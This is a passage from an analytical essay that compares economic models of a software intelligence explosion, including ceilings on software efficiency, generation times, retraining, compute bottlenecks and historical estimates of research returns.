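Another approach leaves r alone and adds a term that slows growth near the ceiling. Biologists model a population in a limited habitat this way, multiplying its exponential growth rate by 1 minus the ratio of the population to its maximum, which produces the S-shaped logistic curve. Ord suggests doing the same for faster-than-exponential growth. He points out that some such term is necessary because the diminishing returns in the Jones equation work the same way at every scale, so they can slow software progress but never stop it. He regards this as a byproduct of the power law, not a fact about research.

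If growth is multiplied by (1 − S/ceiling), the speed after x doublings becomes

v = 2^(kx) · (1 − 2^(x−D))

with k = 0.18 as before. The peak is about 35,000, and it comes less than three doublings from the ceiling. The damping does almost nothing until then because it depends on the software level and not on the number of doublings. After 44 of the 88 doublings, software is at one part in 18 trillion of the ceiling, and the factor differs from 1 only in the fourteenth decimal place. Translated into returns, r is still 2.3 when software is at 1 per cent of the ceiling and 1.3 at 10 per cent.

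Ord writes his damped equation as dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K, where A is his measure of AI capability and f(A) is the growth that would occur without limits. K limits f, not A, and growth stops at the level of A where f(A) equals K. Using the constant-returns law for f and placing that level 88 doublings up gives a peak of about 37,000, nearly the same as the plain logistic factor. Ord does not commit to this form and allows any damping term that starts near zero and eventually exceeds f. Such terms could reproduce every curve in this section.

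*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the world economy by the research organisation Epoch AI, contains a damping factor that acts much earlier. Its software equation is

(dS/dt)/S = g · (log S_max − log S)/(log S_max − log S_0)

S_0 is the starting level of software efficiency and S_max the highest level it can reach, which users of the model can set. The growth rate without a ceiling, g, follows the Jones law, with total research spending in place of the number of researchers. The paper adds the fraction because the Jones law has no upper limit, but many standard algorithms already run as fast as theory allows, up to a constant factor.

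The fraction is the share of the doublings that remain, 1 − x/D. *GATE* does not model a company whose research labour grows directly with its software, but its fraction can be placed in that loop, which gives

v = 2^(kx) · (1 − x/D)

The speed peaks at about 2,000 times its starting value after 80 doublings. The peak comes 1/(k·ln 2) doublings below the ceiling, about eight in this example, however far the ceiling is from the starting point. In the straight-line model, the peak comes after a fixed fraction of the distance to the ceiling, which is 60 per cent when r0 is 2.5.

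*GATE*'s factor and Davidson and Houlden's exponent r both fall in a straight line when plotted against doublings, but the peaks differ (72 and 2,000) because *GATE*'s factor scales the pace, while r determines how much each doubling adds to it. A lower r affects every later doubling too, so its effect compounds. After 66 doublings, three-quarters of the way to the ceiling, *GATE*'s factor has cut the pace to a quarter of what constant returns would give, while the falling r has cut it to about a hundredth.

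### Why the first-year total changes less than the peak

The next table gives the results for r0 = 2.5 and for Davidson and Houlden's median value of 1.2. Peak speeds are relative to the speed just after full automation, and totals are software doublings in the first year.

| Rule | Peak, r0 = 2.5 | Doubling time at that peak | First-year total, r0 = 2.5 | Peak, r0 = 1.2 | First-year total, r0 = 1.2 |
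|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early decline, m = 2 | 12 | 23 hours | 58 | 1.15 | 26 |
| Straight line, m = 1 | 72 | 3.8 hours | 82 | 1.3 | 35 |
| Late decline, m = 0.5 | 730 | 23 minutes | 88 | 1.7 | 45 |
| Pace × share of doublings left | 2,000 | 8 minutes | 88 | 2.5 | 52 |
| Pace × (1 − S/ceiling) | 35,000 | 28 seconds | 88 | 17 | 88 |
| Hard cap | 59,000 | 17 seconds | 88 | 21 | 88 |

At r0 = 2.5, the highest peak speed is about 5,000 times the lowest, but the largest first-year total is only one and a half times the smallest. The totals differ less because the distance to the ceiling limits each one to 88 doublings and because very high speeds don't last. Under the hard cap, speed passes ten times its starting value on day 82, and the remaining 70 doublings take nine days. Speed is above a thousand times its starting value for only about two hours.

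In the straight-line model, the fastest 52 doublings take about 20 days. If they were instant, the company would gain at most 20 days of very slow progress near the ceiling. Only the m = 2 curve falls well short of the ceiling in a year, because its returns collapse while it is still 35 doublings below the ceiling.

The first-year total varies much more between rules when starting returns are lower. At r0 = 1.2 it ranges from 26 to 88 doublings, or from about three to eleven years of overall progress. Even with constant returns up to a hard cap, the loop takes about ten months to reach the ceiling, so any loss of speed on the way reduces the total. The peaks span a narrower range than before, from 1.15 to 21, but the outcomes are quite different. Under the first three rules, growth looks like a steady exponential at a new, higher rate, and under the last two it accelerates visibly for most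 of the year. So the conclusion that the median case stays close to exponential holds throughout the range of pD with a straight-line decline, but it can fail with other shapes.

### Whether evidence could settle the shape

Davidson and Houlden give one reason to expect early decline. Returns in most fields of technology diminish more steeply than they have in software, so software may come to resemble the average field as it matures. The algorithms that already match their theoretical limits suggest that, at least on the narrow problems they solve, a method can instead improve substantially before it has no room left to improve. Neither observation is nearly enough to determine m for AI software as a whole.

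Measuring m directly would be difficult. After ten doublings from r0 = 2.5, r is 2.35 if m is 0.5, 2.2 if m is 1 and 1.96 if m is 2. Telling these cases apart requires measuring r, and its change over a short period, to within a few per cent, whereas Davidson and Houlden's range for r0 runs from 0.4 to 3.6.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers that sits outside this modelling literature. They expect frictions to produce an S-curve, but say that nobody knows where those frictions will set in for automated AI research. They recommend tracking the frictions quantitatively, which seems sensible, though it would mostly show the shape of the curve as it happened.

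The assumed shape of the decline also affects the returns at the start of the simulation. Davidson and Houlden start with an estimate of about 1.7 for r and lower it to a median of 1.2 to account for the progress they expect by 2030. They suppose that software will by then have covered about three of the ten orders of magnitude to the ceiling, so a straight-line decline lowers r by 30%.

Applying the same correction to the other curves gives very different starting values. The value is 1.4 with m = 0.5 and stays at 1.7 with constant returns. With m = 2 it is 0.83, below the threshold, so progress would slow from the first day of full automation. Following each curve to the ceiling 88 doublings later gives peaks of 1 (at the start) for m = 2, 1.3 for the straight line, 5 for m = 0.5 and about 1,900 for the hard cap. All four peaks come from the same estimate of 1.7 and the same value of p.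 This suggests that the shape of the decline matters as much as the inputs Davidson and Houlden vary in their simulations, which all use the straight line.

### Ceilings on parts of the system

So far S has been a single number with a single ceiling. A real AI system combines many algorithms, each with its own limit, and AI researchers will be better at improving some than others. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls, even though the feedback loop passed the test for self-sustaining acceleration when the spurt began. This can happen because the test compares elasticities at one moment, and elasticities can change.

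They describe two ways in which this can happen. The simpler is that one part has a low ceiling. Their example is a kernel, a small program that carries out one basic operation on the chip. If a kernel already runs at 50 per cent of the chip's theoretical speed, further work can at most double its speed, however capable the AI that works on it. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may do so again.

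The other way involves a part that AI doesn't improve. Suppose a system needs two processes, and the computing costs of the two add up. If A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the processes, overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

AI improves only A2. As A2 grows, its process uses a shrinking share of the total computing power, and soon the other process uses nearly all of it. Overall efficiency can't rise above A1, even if A2 becomes infinite. Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law, which *GATE* lists among the fundamental limits to computation.

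For example, suppose the process that AI can improve uses 90 per cent of the computing power at the start. Making it eight times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed to 0.1 + 0.9/8, or 21 per cent of the original amount, so the whole system becomes 4.7 times as efficient. Making the process a thousand times as efficient, which takes about ten doublings, makes the system 9.9 times as efficient, or just over three doublings. Further improvements to the process can never make the system more than 10 times as efficient as it was at the start.

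The acceleration ends well before this limit. In the equation above, the elasticity of A with respect to A2 is the share of total computing cost that the improvable process takes. Call this share σ. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for overall efficiency to accelerate has one term for the strength of the loop and another for the rate at which σ is falling. With the exponents p and β of the basic model, their condition becomes

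σ > (1 + β)/(1 + p)

With r = 2.5 and p = 0.3, β is 0.12, and progress accelerates only while the improvable process uses more than 86 per cent of the computing power. With r = 1.2, the threshold is 96 per cent. If σ starts at 99 per cent and r is 2.5, the acceleration stops after overall efficiency has risen about fourteenfold, or just under four doublings. Software then improves ever more slowly, approaching a total gain of a hundredfold. With the same starting σ and r = 1.2, the acceleration stops after about a fourfold gain.

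These gains are tiny compared with the 88 doublings of the earlier examples. But the calculation assumes that A1 never changes, which is probably too strict. Cunningham and colleagues note that the spurt stalls unless AI also begins to speed up work on the bottleneck. Researchers would have good reason to work on it, since it would by then account for nearly all the cost, and they would have better AI to help them. If they succeeded, a second spurt would follow. Progress might then come in bursts, with r rising and falling as one bottleneck replaced another, and a smooth curve could describe only the average.

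The parts with low ceilings would drop out of such a sequence first. Later research would have fewer parts left to improve, which is one way to produce the early decline of the m = 2 curve. But this argument holds only if low ceilings are common, and so far only a few examples support that.

The abilities people want from AI may also reach a ceiling while its software keeps improving. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help AI find better algorithms from the broad capabilities that matter for the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones are part of the feedback loop, so more efficient algorithms could keep making AI better at optimising algorithms while its other abilities level off, perhaps because suitable training data is lacking. Ord has a related concern. Much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, and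 an AI with unlimited effective compute might still perform poorly on other tasks. His list of possible ceilings includes limits from algorithms, hardware, training data and the AI that starts the loop, so two loops with the same law of motion could stop at different levels.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest recording which kinds of algorithm AI research speeds up most. They expect the largest gains where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures, where checking takes more. A company would see rapid progress of the first kind in both a long acceleration and a spurt of four doublings, so that progress alone would not show which was happening. Ord argues more generally that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on returns at levels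 software has not yet reached.

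## How training time and fixed computing power slow the loop

The curves in the last two sections are based on the assumptions that an improvement starts speeding up research the moment an AI finds it, and that extra AI researchers can always make up for a shortage of computing power. If either assumption fails, progress can stop accelerating while software is still far below its ceiling.

### Progress in rounds

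A better training method gives a company better AI researchers only after the company has used it to train a model. Ord focuses on the length of each round of improvement, called the generation time. An AI can rewrite the scaffolding around a finished model (its prompts and tools) in seconds. Improving pretraining, the long first stage of training, takes months, and designing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades.

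Even if improvements take effect immediately, a loop can accelerate forever without S becoming infinite in finite time. One example is dS/dt = f(S) = S·ln S, where the proportional growth rate of S is ln S and r falls towards 1 without reaching it.

Ord describes how such a loop might arise if S counts AI researchers and weak spillovers between them make each one's contribution proportional to ln S, so that their total contribution is proportional to S·ln S. Multiplying by a further factor of ln(ln S) still doesn't make S reach infinity in finite time, but raising the last factor to any power above 1 does. In continuous equations, this class of growth therefore occupies only a narrow range between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Ord concedes that a little duplicated effort or growing difficulty could easily push a loop out of that range.

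The strip becomes much wider when progress comes in rounds. Suppose every round takes the same time and adds f(S) to the software level S. Only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the software level can't become infinite by then, however steep f is.

| f(S) | Improvements work at once | Every round takes the same time |
|---|---|---|
| S | exponential | exponential |
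| S·ln S | doubly exponential | slightly faster than exponential |
| S² | infinite at a finite date | doubly exponential |
| e^S | infinite at a finite date | a tower of exponentials, one level higher each round |

Software can become infinite at a finite date only if the rounds of improvement get shorter quickly enough. Infinitely many rounds fit into two years if they last 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, but if they last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit and software never becomes infinite. Ord proves that software becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains from them add up to an infinite one.

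The software level reaches infinity at a finite date only if the rounds take a finite total time and the level grows without bound. A loop whose nth round lasts 1/n and multiplies software by 2^S grows extremely fast, but its rounds take infinite total time, so the software level stays finite at every date. A loop whose nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to the software level reaches infinity at a finite date.

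Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that take seconds cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and an agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffolding would soon run out of gains if the underlying model stayed the same. Once rounds reach a minimum length, growth becomes exponential if each round multiplies software by the same factor. In the explosion Ord sketches, software first grows at the pace of human research, accelerates as AI shortens the rounds, continues at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally levels off near its ceiling. The steady phase resembles the fast exponential growth of the model with r0 = 1.2, but here it comes from the minimum generation time and could occur at any r above 1.

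### What fixed rounds do to the linear-decline example

With r0 = 2.5, the straight-line model peaks at one software doubling every 3.8 hours. Rounds longer than that could match this pace only by delivering more than one doubling each. A company that needed a month per round would have to gain about 190 doublings in one round, but the ceiling is only 88 doublings away.

The following calculation, which is not from the papers, shows how the example changes if new software joins the workforce only at the end of each fixed-length round. During a round, the labour factor 2^(px) keeps its value from the start of the round, while improvements keep getting harder to find. The calculation counts software doublings in the first year and leaves the other assumptions unchanged, including p = 0.3, D = 88 and a first doubling time of 11.4 days.

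| Length of a round | r0 = 1.2 | r0 = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (the original model) | 35 | 82 |
| One month | 29 | 81 |
| Three months | 21 | 56 |

Monthly rounds flatten the peak at r0 = 2.5. The fastest month, the seventh, has about 18 doublings, whereas the original model has 52 in 20 days. The total for the year hardly changes, because the loop still has time to get close to the ceiling. Even with three-month rounds, software makes seven years of overall progress in the first year. Ord's argument therefore rules out the infinity and the 3.8-hour doubling time, but still allows a great deal of rapid progress. Ord himself notes that a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human-paced progress into each year.

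The monthly figures are probably still too high, because eighteen doublings in one round would require AI researchers to design a successor about 260,000 times better than themselves without training any models in between. If they could manage only four doublings before they had to train a new model and see how it behaved, a year of monthly rounds would bring at most 48 doublings.

### Spending gains on shorter training runs

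Davidson and Houlden dealt with a related problem a year before Ord's paper. If software improves ever faster while training runs take as long as before, training time limits progress. A company can avoid this by giving up some capability for speed. When a new algorithm halves the computation needed for training, the company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Davidson and Houlden assume that training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles. If the pace would double after N software doublings when training time is ignored, it doubles after N + 1 when training time is included, because one doubling goes toward halving the training time.

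In the notation used here, N is 1/k, so the change replaces k with k/(1 + |k|). At r = 2.5 and p = 0.3, k falls from 0.18 to 0.15 and N rises from 5.6 to 6.6. The sign of k stays the same, so the threshold is still r = 1. The formula also applies when progress slows, because training runs can then lengthen again, which softens the slowdown.

Davidson and Houlden repeated their simulations with this rule and found almost no difference. The probability of at least three years of overall progress within one year was 57 per cent with retraining and 56 per cent without it. For at least ten years of progress within one year, it was 19 per cent with retraining and 17 per cent without. Within four months, the probability of three years of progress was 41 per cent in both cases, and the probability of ten years was 14 per cent with retraining and 12 per cent without. If anything, retraining made very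 rapid progress more likely, which is strange because it should slow progress. But Davidson and Houlden don't trust more than one significant figure, so the increase could be noise.

In the linear-decline example with r0 = 2.5, the retraining rule lowers the peak from 72 to 43 times the starting speed and delays it by about two and a half weeks, but raises the first-year total from 82 doublings to about 86. The gain comes from the last stretch before the ceiling. At r0 = 1.2, where software stays far from the ceiling, the total remains 35. In the original model, k falls without limit as r approaches zero, so progress nearly stops. Under the retraining rule, k can't fall below −1, so the pace can fall by no more than half with each doubling. The gain looks like a side effect of the formula, since longer training runs shouldn't help a company find improvements much faster when few are left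 to find.

The variant doesn't really address Ord's objection, because it penalizes shorter training runs but sets no minimum length. In the example, a run that took three months at full automation would take about two days at the peak. If r stayed constant above 1, software would still become infinite at a finite date, and training time would shrink to zero on the way, as Ord's theorem requires. Ord doubts that training time can shrink to zero, whatever the penalty.

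Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an earlier research note by Davidson, explains the reasoning behind N + 1 and its main weakness, which is that a company can halve a training run only if it can spread the work over enough chips at once. Otherwise, Davidson warns, retraining could slow progress much more.

The note also includes a spreadsheet model in which retraining slows the loop far more than the N + 1 rule implies. Half of the company's computing power does research and the other half continuously retrains the AI, which has just finished a 100-day training run. With N at 4.3, software takes 27 months to become infinite, compared with 8 months if improvements take effect immediately. With N at 1.5, it takes 4.6 months instead of 1.3. Retraining takes this long because new training has to outweigh the 100 days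 already done. After 60 days, each unit of computation is four times as effective as at the start, but the AI's accumulated training has grown by only 60 per cent. If the first run lasts 30 days, retraining roughly doubles the time instead of tripling it.

Under the N + 1 rule, acceleration takes only about 20 per cent longer, because the rule assumes that training runs have been getting shorter for years before full automation. The spreadsheet fits better if full automation arrives suddenly. The length of training runs when it arrives is therefore one of the more useful things to know in advance, and Ord suggests governments might require leading companies to report their generation times. Some improvements, such as running a finished model with less computing power, need no new pretraining. Davidson leaves them out of both calculations and thinks they could allow a very fast takeoff. Ord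 expects loops of this kind to run out of improvements quickly.

### When research runs short of computing power

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. The basic model combines labour L and computing power C in a formula that economists call Cobb-Douglas. A more general formula lets the modeller choose how well one input replaces the other. With equal weights, and with L and C both set to 1 at the start, it is

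R = (½·L^ρ + ½·C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

At ρ = 0 this becomes the Cobb-Douglas formula with α = 0.5. If ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can achieve. If C stays at 1 while L grows without end, L^ρ shrinks to zero and R approaches (½)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2 that is 2^5, so research input can never exceed 32 times its starting level, however many AI researchers the company runs. The limit is about 6 at ρ = −0.4 and 2 at ρ = −1.

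The more AI labour there is, the less each addition helps. The effective value of α, which is the percentage by which R rises when L rises by one per cent, is

α = 1/(1 + L^|ρ|)

With ρ = −0.2, α falls from 1/2 at the start to 1/3 after five doublings of labour, 1/5 after ten and 1/17 after twenty. Since r = λα/β, r falls in the same proportion. A loop that starts at r0 = 2.5 reaches r = 1 after ten doublings, and one that starts at 1.2 reaches it after about two and a half. In general, growth accelerates for log₂(2r0 − 1)/|ρ| doublings.

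Early on, a computing bottleneck looks much like a ceiling. With r0 = 2.5, λ = 0.6, ρ = −0.2 and no ceiling, the speed of improvement peaks at 1.8 times its starting value, and efficiency doubles about 34 times in the first year. In the model with a ceiling and r0 = 1.2, the speed peaks at 1.3 times its starting value, and efficiency doubles about 35 times. The two differ later, because software can't pass a ceiling but keeps improving under a bottleneck, with the speed halving about every eight doublings. The company could also relieve the bottleneck by buying more chips.

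*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) reaches a similar result for research in general. It models research as a set of tasks, some done by machines, in which weak performance on one task holds back the rest. A one per cent improvement in the machines then speeds up progress by one per cent times the machines' share of research spending, and that share falls as the machines improve.

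The choice of date at which L = 1 makes a large difference. The maximum of 32 is measured from today's mix of people and chips. At full automation, Davidson and Houlden's 30 copies per researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, supply 900 times as much labour. If the equal weights apply to today's companies and ρ is −0.2, research input has already risen about tenfold by then and can rise only about threefold more. Labour's weight has also fallen from 0.5 to 0.2 before the loop begins, which would reduce an r of 2.5 to about 1.

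### How severe the bottleneck might be

Researchers at Epoch AI have used this formula to argue that acceleration from software alone would be short, ending before software had improved tenfold. They use an estimate from American manufacturing in which the elasticity of substitution is 0.7. The elasticity measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change, and it equals 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ is about −0.4. With this value, the expression above gives five doublings for r0 = 2.5 and little more than one for r0 = 1.2, which roughly supports their conclusion.

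Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, gives several reasons to expect a ρ closer to zero in AI research. Economists estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Their data cover increases in the number of workers, not in their intelligence or speed. Estimates over longer periods also tend to show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise production around a plentiful input. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

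Davidson also objects to the speed limits that the estimates imply. With ρ at −0.4, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only six times faster than today. He finds any limit below tenfold implausible, because such researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop the failing ones early. He bases this view on his own judgement and on conversations with AI researchers, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low limit.

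Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that bottlenecks would then matter little until labour had grown by about five orders of magnitude. This seems to understate the bottlenecks. With 900 times the labour, or about three orders of magnitude, research input rises 30-fold if ρ is 0 but 10-fold if ρ is −0.2. Labour's weight, which matters more for the loop, is 0.5 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, and when r is anywhere near 1 that difference decides whether progress accelerates. Davidson is more cautious in his forecast, where he gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective compute for training could rise by five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. That is about 40 software doublings, slightly more than the bottlenecked loop with r0 = 2.5 achieves.

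Davidson also objects that a company needs experiments, and computing power is only a means of running them. If better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, a doubling of software efficiency doubles both inputs, so research input doubles whatever the value of ρ and the bottleneck disappears. This holds only for experiments on models of a fixed capability. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the company's best, they can't run more experiments, because the efficiency gains will have gone into making the best model bigger. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from small experiments. He adds that companies have been able to run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments over the past decade, and that algorithms would have improved more slowly if these were the constraint.

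*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) provides the only data on how easily computing power and employees can replace each other. It covers wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and training computation at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to wages, so if the two replace each other easily, companies should have greatly increased computing power per employee.

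Whitfill and Wu estimate that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is 2.58, far above 1, the value below which computing power becomes a bottleneck. They then replaced computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments it could pay for. The best models have grown so quickly that each such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, but companies haven't cut back on experiments accordingly, so the estimate drops to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. For any elasticity below 1, Whitfill and Wu find that growth can become explosive only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, and it would mean that human researchers alone could cause an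 explosion.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how companies split computing power between research and training. It came from a press report that OpenAI used a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. That assumption determines the number of frontier experiments, and they concede that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The staff numbers also include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but the high estimate falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when they use data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing power differently. The last figure is below 1 and corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, inside Davidson's range. At that value, a loop with r0 = 2.5 would accelerate for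 about 17 of the 88 doublings before its ceiling.

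## Measuring the starting returns from research history

The curves in the last three sections start from assumed values of r0, mostly 1.2 and 2.5. Nobody can observe r at full automation yet, so researchers estimate it from periods when people did the research. They then adjust the estimate for how AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would differ from human researchers.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

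While people do the research, and if computing power plays no part, the law of motion becomes

pace = constant × L^λ × S^(−β)

Write g_S for the pace, which is the growth rate of software, and g_L for the growth rate of the number of researchers. The pace itself then changes at the proportional rate λ·g_L − β·g_S. If the pace is steady, this is zero, and

r = λ/β = g_S/g_L

A field whose efficiency doubles every year while its workforce doubles every two years has an r of 2.

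Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. They apply it to the American economy, where productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research input by 5.15 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014. The ratio is 0.27, so each doubling of research input came with about a quarter of a doubling in productivity.

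The method can underestimate r when a field's workforce starts growing faster, because the pace of progress takes years to adjust. Suppose the workforce has long grown by half each year and then starts to grow 2.4-fold each year, which roughly doubles its exponential growth rate. The measured ratio immediately falls to about half the true r. With λ at 0.6, it is still about 18 per cent too low three years later.

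Deciding which researchers to count is harder. Erdil and colleagues point out that the input for chess programs could be the people who work on the best engines or everyone in the world who studies game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrow group starts small and grows much faster than the broad one, so counting it gives a lower r. The count may also leave out other drivers of progress, such as computing power for experiments. Efficiency is just as hard to measure, because a new algorithm may save a lot of computation on large problems and little on small ones.

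### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI applied more careful statistical versions of this idea to five kinds of software. Eth and Davidson list the central estimates.

| Field | Estimate of r | What became more efficient | Measure of research input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | running time | tests of proposed changes |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | running time | authors of papers |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | training computation | authors of papers |
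| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | training data | authors of papers |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | running time | authors of papers |

(Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, and satisfiability solvers look for a way to make a logical formula true. Davidson and Houlden give 1.6 for satisfiability and 3.5 for "problem solvers", but this looks like a slip in copying, since Epoch has no separate category of that name.)

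The chess estimate has by far the best data. Stockfish is an open-source chess engine, and its developers measure how many rating points each accepted change adds. They also know that each doubling of computing time adds about 99 points, so they can convert every change into an equivalent amount of computation. The input is the number of tests the project runs, which it also records. The estimated r is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, slightly below the threshold of 1 but not by enough to exclude it.

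For each of the other four fields, Epoch's researchers started with a broad range of possible values for r and updated it on a single average growth rate covering several years. All four medians are above 1, but none is statistically distinguishable from 1. For computer vision, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch places more weight on chess than on the other four and concludes that the data don't provide strong evidence that software alone could sustain accelerating growth.

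Eth and Davidson add a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median algorithm family improved by 28 per cent a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year, which makes r about 4. They advise treating this estimate with particular caution. Most of those programmers never worked on the algorithms in question, so growth in their number may not track growth in the relevant research effort.

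Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have since estimated starting returns of 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision. Their language-model estimate is the only one here for the technology that would run the self-improvement loop.

### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five steps

Davidson and Houlden start with the estimate for computer vision, which they consider the best of Epoch's data for their purpose, and multiply it by five factors to reach their median r0 of 1.2. The last column of the table, which is not in their paper, gives the final value without the step in that row.

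| Adjustment | Factor | Running estimate | Final r0 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Improvements after pretraining | 1.45 | 4 | 0.8 |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 0.75 | 3 | 1.6 |
| No growth in the scale of hardware | 0.56 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Returns worsen before full automation | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The upward steps multiply the estimate by 2.9 and the downward steps cut it by 70 per cent, so the final estimate is close to the initial one. Dropping either upward step lowers the final estimate below 1, and dropping any downward step raises it to 1.6 or more.

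**Capability.** The vision estimate counts savings in training computation, but a company can use those savings to train a better model. Davidson and Houlden therefore count each doubling of training efficiency as two software doublings. They base this conversion on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a slightly lower rate, and on studies of human productivity, which suggest a higher one. The conversion is speculative, and it raises the estimate more than the other upward step does.

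They therefore check the result with an estimate that leaves out capability. A doubling of training efficiency brings less than a doubling of running efficiency, which lowers the estimated returns from 1.4 to about 1. Savings from other techniques, such as training a small model to imitate a larger one, bring the estimate to between 1 and 2. They call this broadly consistent with 1.2. But the check omits the three downward adjustments, which also apply to running efficiency. Including them lowers the range to between 0.3 and 0.6, so the check doesn't show that the loop would accelerate without the speculative conversion.

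**Improvements after pretraining.** Fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting make a finished model more useful, but the vision data leave them out. Eth and Davidson cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that these methods have recently contributed as much as a threefold yearly increase in training computation, compared with 2.8-fold from better training algorithms. If taken at face value, this estimate would double r. Davidson and Houlden instead multiply r by 1.45, because these gains may run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. There is good reason to raise r, but the size of the increase is a judgement. The adjustment also assumes that research effort on these methods grew no faster than effort on computer vision, since faster growth would increase the denominator of r.

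**Computing power for experiments.** Past progress came partly from a growing supply of chips, and the loop has a fixed supply. The basic model says how large the correction should be. If α is 0.5 and computing power for experiments grew at the rate g_C, the returns to labour alone are

r = (g_S/g_L)/(1 + g_C/g_L)

If computing power grew as fast as the number of researchers, r should be cut in half, and the chain would end at 0.8. Davidson and Houlden cut r by a quarter, which corresponds to computing power growing a third as fast. They chose the smaller cut because they consider near-frontier experiments the most important, and the number of those hasn't grown. If only those experiments counted, r would need no correction and the chain would end at 1.6. The same uncertainty produced Whitfill and Wu's two opposite results, and here it is enough to move r0 across the threshold.

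Each larger generation of machines may have made possible a new set of easy improvements that could not be found on smaller ones. Davidson and Houlden estimate the size of this effect from two measurements of progress in image recognition. OpenAI held model performance fixed and found that the computation needed for training halved every 16 months. Epoch used a method that allows for growing scale and found a halving time of nine months. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply their estimate of the returns by 9/16, the ratio of the two halving times.

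The evidence for this factor is weak. The two studies cover different periods and use different methods, and the 95 per cent interval around Epoch's nine months runs from 4 to 25 months, so the whole difference could be noise. The true effect could also be much larger. Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a roughly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. A loop on fixed chips would find very few such improvements if they appear only when hardware grows, but the correction should be mild if researchers can keep finding them on a large stock of chips that no longer grows.

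The final step lowers r to account for returns worsening over the three orders of magnitude of progress expected by 2030, using the straight-line correction described earlier. With the ceiling ten orders of magnitude above today's software, each order of magnitude of progress lowers r by 0.17.

### Why the starting returns and the ceiling are linked

The last step uses an estimate of the ceiling to calculate r0. If r is 1.7 today and software improves by three orders of magnitude before full automation, with D' orders of magnitude still to go, then

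r0 = 1.7 × D'/(D' + 3)

A more distant ceiling therefore means higher starting returns as well as more room for improvement. Across Davidson and Houlden's range for D', 6 to 16, r0 rises from 1.13 to 1.43.

Their median values aren't fully consistent. The midpoint of the range is 11 orders of magnitude after full automation, or 14 from today. They use 14 in a variant that starts from current AI, but the calculation of r0 uses ten. With 14, the decline before full automation is smaller and r0 is 1.34. In the straight-line model with p = 0.3 and D = 88, speed then peaks at 1.9 times its starting value instead of 1.3, and software doubles about 44 times in the first year instead of 35.

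This correction is small compared with the range Davidson and Houlden allow for r0, from 0.4 to 3.6. The link between returns and distance to the ceiling matters more for the extreme cases. Davidson and Houlden sample the two from separate distributions, although returns should tend to be higher when the ceiling is further away. Linking them would make both very large and very small gains somewhat more common.

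### Two returns instead of one

All of these estimates describe AI research labour with a single number, so they imply that enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

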